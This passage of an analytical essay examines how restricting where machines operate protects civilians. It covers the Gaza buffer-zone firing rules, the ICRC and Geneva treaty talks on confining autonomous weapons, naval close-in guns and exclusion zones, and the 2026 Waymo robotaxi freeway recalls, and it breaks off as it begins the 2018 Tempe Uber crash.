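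The army denied that the rules of engagement had changed. It said that soldiers must remove threats while avoiding harm to uninvolved civilians as far as possible, and that it had clarified procedures after incidents it considered problematic. Both accounts could be true. The written rules may always have required a threat, while battalion commanders told their men that crossing the line was enough. In that case, the clarification would have changed how soldiers treated people approaching the line without changing the rules.

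The procedure brings recognition back into the zone with fairly little effort. A soldier only needs to see how a person reacts to a shout or a warning shot, not know who the person is. Someone who is lost will probably stop or turn round, and an attacker probably won't. The test is far from perfect, because a deaf or terrified person may also keep moving, and a bullet in the knee can cripple or kill. But it gives most people who have crossed by mistake a chance to correct it.

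Several officers told ynet that the change followed incidents that drew criticism. In one, soldiers shot a Palestinian who used crutches. In another, they killed two drivers of humanitarian aid trucks near the line. It would have been especially hard to pass these people off as attackers. If the officers are right, the military relaxed the presumption of hostility after its most visible errors, and the shooting of an ordinary man looking for firewood might never have prompted a review.

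The officers' security objections deserve an answer. They acknowledged that people approach or cross the line every day and that not all are terrorists, but said Hamas may use some civilians to test where troops are and how they respond. They feared that Hamas would interpret restraint as weakness, and saw signs that the group was reorganising. One complained that drones and large numbers of people were crossing without soldiers getting permission to fire.

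A soldier who shouts and waits gives a real attacker more time and reveals a position. But if Hamas is sending civilians to probe the line, an order to kill everyone who crosses mostly kills civilians, who may not even know they are being used. The law of war doesn't permit that as a way to deter Hamas. It would be better to make the wait safer by placing barriers, cameras and loudspeakers well in front of the troops. One reserve officer said the old order was to neutralise "any enemy" who crossed, while another said it covered any adult. The first version would raise few legal problems if soldiers could tell who was an enemy.

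There is little sign yet that the line has become much safer. In July, a spokesman for the UN human rights office said that the army still appeared to fire routinely on people just for being near it. The office reported up to 23 deaths near the line in one week, compared with a recorded average of about 11 a week up to February. One violent week is not conclusive, particularly as an arrest procedure would not affect air strikes.

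At about the time the officers spoke, the remote guns reappeared in a new form. Carroll (2026), in *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans*, cites human rights groups and journalists in Gaza who report that Israel has installed 23 cranes carrying remotely operated machine guns. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, said that a shot from one of them hit a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent. An operator far from the line is in no personal danger and can wait longer than a soldier on the ground before firing. But the procedure would still need soldiers nearby to make arrests.

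## Proposals to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians

In Vietnam and Gaza, soldiers used zones to justify shooting people they had not identified. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), by contrast, wants to limit where autonomous weapons can be used in order to protect civilians. These weapons select and strike targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. The ICRC would ban some of them and allow the rest only under strict conditions, including that no civilians are present.

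### The Red Cross position

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) begins its argument with how autonomous weapons work. After a person activates one, its sensors search for anything that matches a target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person does not choose the particular object, the moment or the exact place of the strike. This definition includes landmines, which are a crude form of autonomous weapon.

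The law of war requires whoever launches an attack to judge whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. People who don't know what their weapon will hit cannot judge a single strike. They have to judge every strike it might make, anywhere in its area, for as long as it is active. That is feasible only if there are few possibilities, so the ICRC proposes limits that would reduce them:

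| Limit | Reason |
|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships | Soldiers may borrow a utility truck, but fleeing civilians drive similar trucks |
| Short duration and small area | Less can change between activation and strike |
| Few strikes per activation | The user has fewer outcomes to foresee |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Fewer bystanders, and fewer civilian vehicles to mistake for targets |
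| A person who can supervise and switch the weapon off, or self-destruction where that is not feasible | Somebody can cancel an attack that has become unlawful |

The ICRC would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon regardless of location. One is any weapon whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, which would probably include those that keep learning after activation. The other is any weapon designed or used to target people. A sensor may have difficulty distinguishing a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise it to fire.

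The second ban, on targeting people, would make it matter much less whether a place is empty. If South Korea set its sentry gun to fire by itself, the gun would be illegal even in a part of the DMZ with no civilians. An army also could not declare a free-fire zone and release autonomous weapons to attack whoever stayed. The requirement that an area have no civilians would mainly protect people near a tank or radar, or inside a vehicle that the weapon mistook for a target. But if states limited where the weapons could be used without banning the targeting of people, a mistake about who was in the area could be as deadly as it was in Vietnam.

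### Guns that defend ships

The ICRC argues that armed forces already observe most of these limits. They generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and nearly always with a human supervisor.

The classic example is the close-in weapon system, a gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, has six barrels and its own radar. In automatic mode it searches for fast objects approaching the ship, tracks them and fires. A missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres per second, detected six kilometres away, arrives in 20 seconds. The crew therefore makes its main decision earlier, when it puts the gun in automatic mode, although it can still stop the gun. Leaving it off can also be dangerous. In 1987, the Phalanx on the American frigate Stark was on standby when two Iraqi missiles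 hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

The gun needs very little ability to recognize targets, because almost nothing civilian flies low and straight at a warship at close to the speed of sound. Its effective range is also only about a mile, so the crew has a small area to worry about. Being at sea would not be enough by itself to protect civilians. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for a fighter and shot it down with missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

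Close-in guns have also hit the wrong targets. During a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on the American ship El Paso hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell. Some rounds struck another American ship, the Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane towing a practice target, but both crew members survived. The victims belonged to the gun's own navy or an ally's, so these cases involve little moral hazard.

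The 1989 accident also shows that the area to keep clear includes wherever the bullets may land. When the US Army used a land version of the Phalanx in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells, it chose ammunition that self-destructs in the air, to reduce the danger to people below.

### Exclusion zones at sea

Navies cannot always find an empty stretch of sea, so they sometimes declare an exclusion zone. The *San Remo Manual* of 1994, a restatement of the law of war at sea by a group of naval and legal experts, says that a belligerent cannot escape its legal duties by establishing a zone, and that the same law applies inside it and outside. The manual requires the belligerent to announce the zone publicly, and to make it no larger and keep it no longer than military necessity strictly requires. It is not a treaty, but naval lawyers often rely on it.

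Britain's zone around the Falkland Islands in 1982 shows why the rule has to apply both inside and outside a zone. After Argentina seized the islands, Britain declared a zone with a radius of 200 nautical miles, at first only for Argentine warships and naval auxiliaries. From 30 April, it announced that it would regard any military or civil ship or aircraft there without British permission as hostile and liable to attack. Read literally, this was the same presumption that American troops applied in free-fire zones. Under the San Remo rule, a neutral trawler that strayed into the zone would remain a civilian ship, which the British could have challenged or stopped but not sunk merely for being there. They did attack an Argentine trawler, the Narwal, inside the zone, but it had been shadowing their fleet and had a naval officer on board, so they had a reason other than its position.

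A British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside the zone on 2 May, killing 323 people. Critics objected to the attack because of its location, but the ship was an enemy warship and therefore a lawful target anywhere on the high seas. Britain had also warned Argentina in April that it would act against threatening forces outside the zone.

Staying outside the zones did not protect neutral ships either. In June, Argentine aircraft bombed the Hercules, a Liberian-registered tanker, nearly 500 miles from the islands and outside both sides' zones. An unexploded bomb remained inside the ship, and the owners had to scuttle it. They sued Argentina in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 1989 that Argentina was immune.

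An even worse mistake nearly happened as the British fleet sailed south. Its ships were preparing to shoot down what they took for an Argentine reconnaissance jet that had been following them. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, recalled in his memoirs having the aircraft's course checked against airline routes. It matched that of a Brazilian airliner flying from South Africa to Rio de Janeiro, and he called off the attack. The check took only moments, and it was necessary even over a nearly empty ocean.

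Few neutral ships had reason to go near the Falklands, so the zone was little burden to bystanders. The same zone in the Persian Gulf would have closed some of the world's busiest shipping routes.

### The negotiations in Geneva

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the 1996 rules on mines, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements for a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, includes three provisions about foreseeing or limiting what a weapon does:

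- It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires.
- States should keep those effects under control, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.
- States should confine the weapons to "a defined perimeter" and to military objects, to make harm to civilians less likely.

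Only the first is a prohibition, while the other two describe what states "should" do. None of them requires the perimeter to be free of civilians. Unlike the 1996 rules on minefields, the draft also does not require an army to mark the perimeter.

The December draft was provisional. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another version from June 2026, a draft report from July and a revision dated 3 September, the day before the group adopted its final report by consensus. Before the last session, the ICRC (2026) urged states to add a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to those that are military by nature.

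According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the group's chair called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The December wording is therefore evidence of what governments were prepared to consider, not necessarily of what they adopted. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress but gave states enough to start negotiating a treaty.

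On 20 November 2026, the review conference failed to agree to start negotiating legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. It decided that experts should keep drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention works by consensus, so those states could not overrule a few opponents. The ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general had called for a finished treaty by 2026.

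Governments disagree more about who should set limits on place and time than about whether to set them. In 2023 the expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, restrict where and for how long autonomous weapons operate. A US directive that year required the weapons to finish their engagements within a time and area that matched the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or request input from the operator. The directive leaves the limits to the commander, whereas the ICRC would write restrictions into a treaty.

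Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye insisted that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control.

Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The proposal concerned the part of the text that had included the limits on area and duration in December. The American phrase is close to how tribunals usually judge commanders, by what they could reasonably believe at the time. But a commander who trusted a poor intelligence report might meet that standard in a place full of civilians, whereas the ICRC's condition depends on whether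 civilians are actually there.

### Finding a place empty and making it empty

A rule that allows autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent is less strict than it sounds, because an attacker could try to meet it in three ways. A navy can find an empty stretch of sea. An army can remove the people who live in a valley. It can also drop leaflets, declare the valley empty and treat it as empty even if people are still there.

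Declaring an area free of civilians does not satisfy the rule, because it does not change who is there. A declaration may still work in practice if the attacker alone judges whether the condition is met. Removing everyone, however, would satisfy the rule as worded. If American troops had managed to remove every farmer from the Song Ve Valley, the valley would have counted as a place without civilians.

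The ICRC does not distinguish between finding places without civilians and creating them when it describes current practice. Its 2025 paper refers to situations where civilians are not present or where forces take measures, such as barriers, to exclude them. A summary the ICRC added for *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) shortens this to "absent or excluded". Excluding people may mean fencing off an air-defence battery, which affects the neighbours very little, or clearing a kilometre-wide strip of farmland, as Israel did in Gaza.

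The ICRC intends its proposals to add to existing law, so current limits on moving civilians would still apply. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying army to transfer people by force. The army may temporarily evacuate an area if the population's security or imperative military reasons demand it, but must bring people home once the fighting there ends. Some evacuations save lives, and the law requires defenders to try to move civilians away from military targets where feasible. But "imperative military reasons" is open to interpretation, and a treaty that allowed a useful weapon only in places without civilians would give armies another reason to remove civilians, who would suffer the harms of displacement.

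### Why commanders cannot specify a battlefield in advance

A factory owner can list nearly everything that will enter a robot cell, but in war the enemy tries to make any such list wrong. The ICRC points to hacking, deceptive signals, other countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with the enemy's weapons, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Whether something is a lawful target can also change. A civilian truck that soldiers have requisitioned for a journey to the front is a military objective only while they are using it.

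A finding that an area is empty also goes out of date. Suppose a weapon can cause harm up to two kilometres from a given point, and a drone has just confirmed that there is nobody within ten kilometres. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour can cross the eight kilometres in between in eight minutes. After that, the drone's check guarantees nothing. In general, a check is good for

T = (R − r) / v

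where R is the radius that someone has checked, r is the radius within which the weapon can do harm, and v is the speed of the fastest civilian who might arrive. To hover for two hours on the strength of one check, the weapon would need a checked radius of 122 kilometres. If everyone nearby travels on foot at five kilometres per hour, the original check lasts 96 minutes. This is much the same calculation as the one for a sensor around an unfenced robot, and it explains why limits on area and duration belong with the condition about civilians. It also assumes that the drone can see people in cellars, which it cannot.

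Software may increasingly check whether an area is free of civilians. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 military testing practices and found that AI agents undermine the assumptions behind them. One assumption is that testers can specify a system's inputs beforehand. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent assembling a picture of activity at sea chooses which platforms to consult based on the gaps it identifies. If it overlooks a gap, it may show an unchecked stretch of water as empty.

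They studied command software, not weapons, and inferred these problems from how agents work without running experiments. They think testers can still support narrow claims, such as that a system is reliable within defined mission limits. They also recommend an expiry date for evidence of a system's reliability, and evidence that an area is empty needs one for the same reason.

### Wording that would close the gap

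A treaty could prevent armies from meeting the condition by declaration or displacement with a clause along these lines:

1. Before activating the weapon, the user must verify by current observation that there are no civilians anywhere it could harm them.
2. A warning, an order to leave or the declaration of a zone does not count as verification.
3. The user must keep checking while the weapon is active, and must stop it if a civilian enters or the checks lapse.
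4. If the user loses contact with the weapon, it must make itself harmless before the last check expires.
5. No party may displace civilians in order to satisfy this condition.

Much of this has precedents. Attackers must already do everything feasible to verify their targets and to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and the ICRC maintains that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own. A 1907 convention required unanchored naval mines to become harmless within an hour after those who laid them lost control of them. The clause's main changes would be to remove the word "feasible", refuse to accept declarations as proof, and prevent attackers from qualifying to use the weapon by displacing civilians.

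Commanders would have serious objections. They want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely controlled one, but they would usually need a link to fulfil a duty to keep checking for civilians and stop the attack. Under the fourth point, they could still use the weapon without a link, but only briefly. A munition that has to disarm itself after eight minutes cannot wait for a tank to come out of a forest. Sending drones to look for civilians may also reveal where the attack will come.

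An enemy could exploit a rule confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians by bringing a few civilians into the area or preventing them from leaving. Using people as shields is illegal, but that would not help the attacker much at the time. The attacker could still use weapons aimed by a person, within the ordinary rules on civilian harm, so the enemy would gain protection only from autonomous weapons.

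It is impossible to prove that nobody is hiding in a town, so a rule confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians would, taken literally, ban them from most inhabited places. The ICRC might welcome that result, but the major military powers would probably not agree to it. A standard of reasonable certainty would be easier to apply and to agree on, though it would leave some doubt about whether civilians were present.

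Russia argues that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harm of war. If a machine did distinguish tanks from trucks better than frightened soldiers do, keeping it out of inhabited areas could lead to more civilian deaths. But confining the weapon is safer until armies demonstrate this ability with error rates from realistic conditions, including attempts to deceive the machine.

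The hardest case for these proposals is a defensive weapon used in a populated area. Phalanx guns in Iraq fired at rockets and mortar shells over inhabited areas, and the active protection systems that shoot down missiles aimed at tanks can operate in inhabited streets. A rule confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians would forbid both uses. A sensible treaty would make an exception for weapons that fire only at incoming munitions, provided the user expects the debris and stray rounds to do less harm than the munition would. Since a rocket in flight carries no people, the main risk of error is in where the gun's own bullets land.

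## Robotaxis and the limits of where they drive

Robotaxis have to drive among people to pick up passengers, so the companies that run them cannot rely on a rule that keeps civilians out of the area. These companies depend on recognition for most of what happens on the road, and use restriction mainly to limit which roads and weather the cars drive in. This is an easier case morally than a free-fire zone because the restriction applies to the car and does not require anyone to leave home.

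Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading American robotaxi service. It operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its crash record on city streets is very good, but in 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes.

### What an operational design domain contains

J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, classifies driving automation by level. It defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to function. These can include geography, weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road. Robotaxis are Level 4 systems, which drive without a human ready to take over, but only inside their ODD. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

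Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out the domain that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. The last column, which is not from the letter, gives the usual way to check each condition.

| Condition | Approved domain | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots, driveways | Map |
| Speed | All speed limits | Map and signs |
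| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless trips with widespread snow or ice on the road | Sensors and forecasts |
| Time | Day and night | Clock |
| Area | Marked parts of Northern and Southern California | Position on the map |

The list has no row for map coverage, but Waymo maps and tests an area before it sends in cars without drivers, so in practice its maps limit where the cars can go. The list also leaves out other road users. A company could define its operating domain to avoid them, for example by keeping a driverless truck on freeways, where there are normally no pedestrians. Waymo instead relies on its software to recognise whoever is on the street.

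The domain California approves for Waymo excludes very little apart from snow and places outside its boundaries. Freeways were included, and there was no exception for construction zones. Within that domain, Waymo sets narrower limits, which it can change by the hour, the type of road or the weather, so the company mostly decides where its cars drive on a given day.

### Detecting the edge of the domain

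A geographical limit is the easiest to enforce. The software tracks the car's position and plans routes only within the permitted area. Waymo can exclude a road or a whole class of roads in the same way. Drivers of some Teslas, by contrast, could switch on a driver-assistance system on roads it was not designed for, with fatal results.

Conditions that change during a trip are harder to handle. A car that encounters heavy snow has to detect it and then reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car might stop in a parking space, on the shoulder of a freeway or, if nothing better is available, in its current lane.

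An industrial robot arm can nearly always stop where it is, but a car that does the same on a freeway may cause a crash. Moving to a better place is also risky. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and failed to recognise that a person was underneath the car. The car then tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet.

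A faster car also has less time to detect the boundary. Braking at a comfortable three metres per second squared, a car needs about 140 metres to stop from 65 miles per hour and about 21 metres from 25 miles per hour. To stop before a row of cones, it must therefore recognise them nearly seven times as far away on the freeway as on the city street, and also allow for its reaction time.

Restricting a robotaxi to a driving domain often works only if the car can detect the domain's edge, so restriction brings back part of the recognition problem it was supposed to avoid. A fence around a robot cell works even if the robot doesn't detect it. The car must also respond correctly once it detects the edge. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because a car on a faster road might detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall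 Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator.

### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's online safety hub. The hub compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the hub's percentages and differences.

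| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The percentage is based on only three serious crashes, but even if Waymo was lucky and nine would have been typical, the reduction would still be about 84%. The improvement is smallest in rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 88 rear-end collisions with injuries, against an expected 169.

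To build the human benchmark for their peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million Waymo miles (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues started with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. They then kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, and excluded freeways.

Next, they count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then hits another car also has one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing that rate with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous as equally good drivers.

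The benchmark must also account for where Waymo drives within each county. In a hypothetical example, human drivers have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, so they average 1.6. If Waymo does 60% of its driving downtown, the fair comparison is 2.8. A robotaxi with two crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers against the 1.6 average but better against the adjusted 2.8. With this adjustment, Waymo could not improve its score much by choosing quiet streets. The figures therefore measure how well the cars drive inside their limits, and provide little evidence of how they would do elsewhere.

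Finally, the method raises the human benchmark for crashes that cause any injury, because people do not report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in these crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should.

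The method still does not adjust for time of day, and neither the robotaxi data nor the human data includes much driving in snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, but newer cars explain little of the gap. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

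Waymo has an interest in publishing good safety figures, but federal rules require it to report its crashes, and anyone can download the list and check the calculations. The main weaknesses are in the comparison with human drivers. It leaves out crashes that a Waymo may have contributed to without touching anyone, because police records leave out human drivers in that position too. It also pools every version of the software since the service began, so a bad recent update would hardly show. Waymo has not driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

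The crash comparison excludes freeways because Waymo says it has driven too few miles on them. Even with freeways included, it would have missed much of the trouble in 2026, because driving through a closed lane without hitting anybody is not a crash.

### Into the closed lanes

According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo has offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The best account of what went wrong in the spring of 2026 is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July.

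On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. On 19 April it happened five more times. Road crews had planned these closures, so in principle Waymo could have marked them on its maps. The company's safety committee restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane and into active construction. By then the first restriction had ended or did not apply to those roads. According to the filing, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. As with the floods, the second fault could occur even if the car had seen the boundary.

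The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and in June Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, a figure press reports often rounded to 4,000. Waymo owns all the cars and can change their software itself, so a recall of this kind doesn't require taking them to a garage. The filing describes 13 entries and mentions unspecified "other events", so 13 is a minimum.

The first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. According to the July version, the new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and allowed its remote staff to help more. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless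 car by 29 June.

On 14 August, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service, approved Waymo's safety plan for a larger service area that included San Diego and Sacramento (CPUC, 2026).

The cars then began entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, summarises the November recall documents, which list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the filing as saying that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The three incidents on 9 November happened after that update and involved cars driving into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

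The DMV also cited an incident in which three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates it to 5 November. It may be one of the first eight incidents or the 9 November incident with a different date. Either way, the total in the filing is 11.

At about the same time, police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across the lanes to slow everyone behind them. A Waymo tried to pass them. Potter describes an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

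California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesman who called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. The state will lift the ban when Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also took its cars off freeways in the other states, where California has no authority. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

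| Recall | Vehicles | Incidents in the filing | Temporary restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods, May 2026 | 3,791 | – | Tighter weather limits |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | At least 13 | Off freeways |
| Closed lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | Off freeways |

The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the November one also covered the sixth, so the rise from 3,871 to 4,488 cars does not mean that the defect spread within the same group of cars.

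### Restriction as a stopgap

Taking the cars off freeways immediately stopped them from entering closed freeway lanes, and this restriction is easy to enforce because the map shows which roads are freeways. The update of 6 November was meant to keep the cars on freeways but out of closed lanes, yet three cars entered closed lanes within days. This restriction was harder to enforce because crews move cones every night and a map can be wrong about them, so it depended on good information and good recognition.

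Waymo used restriction sensibly in the spring. Its committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on 20 April, nine days after the first and one day after the other five, and it met the day after the Bay Area incidents. Its mistake was to reopen the freeways with a remedy that turned out to be incomplete. Waymo responded more slowly in the autumn, when its cars stayed on freeways through eight incidents in five weeks, although it may have learned of some of them only later.

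Other people were exposed to the defect until each restriction began. Construction workers were most at risk because they were on foot where cars were not supposed to drive. They relied on cones for protection, but the cars drove between the cones. Unlike repairers in a robot cell, the workers were not employed by the company that ran the machine and had no padlock to keep it switched off.

Passengers were also at risk. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, who was in one of the Bay Area cars in May: "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". The passengers had at least chosen to ride, though few of them can have known about the incidents in Phoenix a month earlier. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the autumn incidents, but a single error at freeway speed near people on foot could cause serious harm.

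The case for calling this moral hazard in the strict sense is fairly weak. Waymo owns the cars, faces lawsuits if they injure somebody, and lost access to freeways in its most important state. It also has a strong reason for caution in what happened to Cruise. California suspended Cruise's permits after the 2023 accident, and Cruise's parent company, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis. Still, an injury would have harmed a worker far more than a few weeks of slower rides would have harmed Waymo, so some risk shifted to workers even if the company took reasonable care.

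### The pressure to widen the domain

Freeways are valuable to a taxi company. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that avoiding them makes some trips longer, and that riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow journeys before Waymo began using them. Being first also matters, and eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reports that Waymo was the first company in the US to offer the public driverless freeway rides and planned to extend them to more cities.

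Waymo loses money every week that its cars stay off freeways, so it has a strong reason to improve their recognition, whereas an army that declares a valley hostile has less reason to learn who lives there. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, although KQED describes California's order as covering tests as well. Losing money also makes it tempting to declare a remedy finished too early, so an outside body should decide when the restriction ends, as the DMV now does in California but not elsewhere.

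Waymo argues that it should expand before its cars are perfect because delay would lead to more deaths. Its hub cites a model by the research organisation RAND in which deploying cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about one fewer serious-injury crash than average human drivers for every five million miles driven. A restriction that sends passengers back to human drivers therefore also leads to injuries, even if nobody can identify the victims. But Waymo's figure comes from city streets, and applying it to freeways assumes that the cars have the same safety advantage there. The closed-lane incidents give some reason to doubt that.

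### Harms that are not crashes

Crash tables leave out some of the harm that robotaxis cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars would stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A crash benchmark would not count this if no child was crossing.

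A stopped car can also do harm. San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 about driverless cars that blocked its engines or drove into emergency scenes. When a power cut put out many of the city's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions and held up traffic until the company suspended its service. Stopping may be the safest response when one car can't interpret its surroundings, but a poor one when a whole fleet has the same problem at once. Waymo's crash statistics would not include a patient who died because stopped cars delayed an ambulance.

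Rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 address part of this. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Sierra Daily News reports that local officials can send a company the boundary of a temporary no-entry area, which its cars must leave or avoid.

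That is an exclusion zone that applies only to machines. Every car subject to the order receives it and can follow it, and nobody loses a home or a harvest when the car leaves. The car also doesn't have to recognise the boundary, because somebody has sent it the coordinates. Highway crews could send coordinates for every lane closure, but the incidents in Phoenix show the limit of this approach, because cars drove into closures there even though crews had planned them.

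Restriction also leaves some people without the service. A company will naturally choose busy districts with mild weather. Someone who cannot drive and lives in a snowy village gets nothing from a robotaxi in Phoenix. They are no worse off than before, unless competition from robotaxis closes the taxi firms and bus routes they use when they visit the city. Still, the safety gains go first to places that already have other ways to get around.

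The evidence that would justify freeway expansion is still missing. Waymo plans to publish separate crash rates for freeways once its driverless cars have driven enough miles on them, but the cars cannot add to those miles while they are off the freeways.

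## Crashes in Tempe and Florida outside what the designers assumed

Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes, but the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 was on an approved route, in dry weather and within its speed cap. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber had kept the car within the geographical limit of its operational design domain, but had not designed the software for what people do on the roads there.

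Three crashes in Florida had nearly the opposite problem. Tesla told owners that its Autopilot driver-assistance system was meant for roads with entry and exit ramps, where traffic does not normally cross. The limit was sensible, but drivers could switch Autopilot on almost anywhere.

### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras. The software used these sensors to detect objects, classify each as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predict where it would go.

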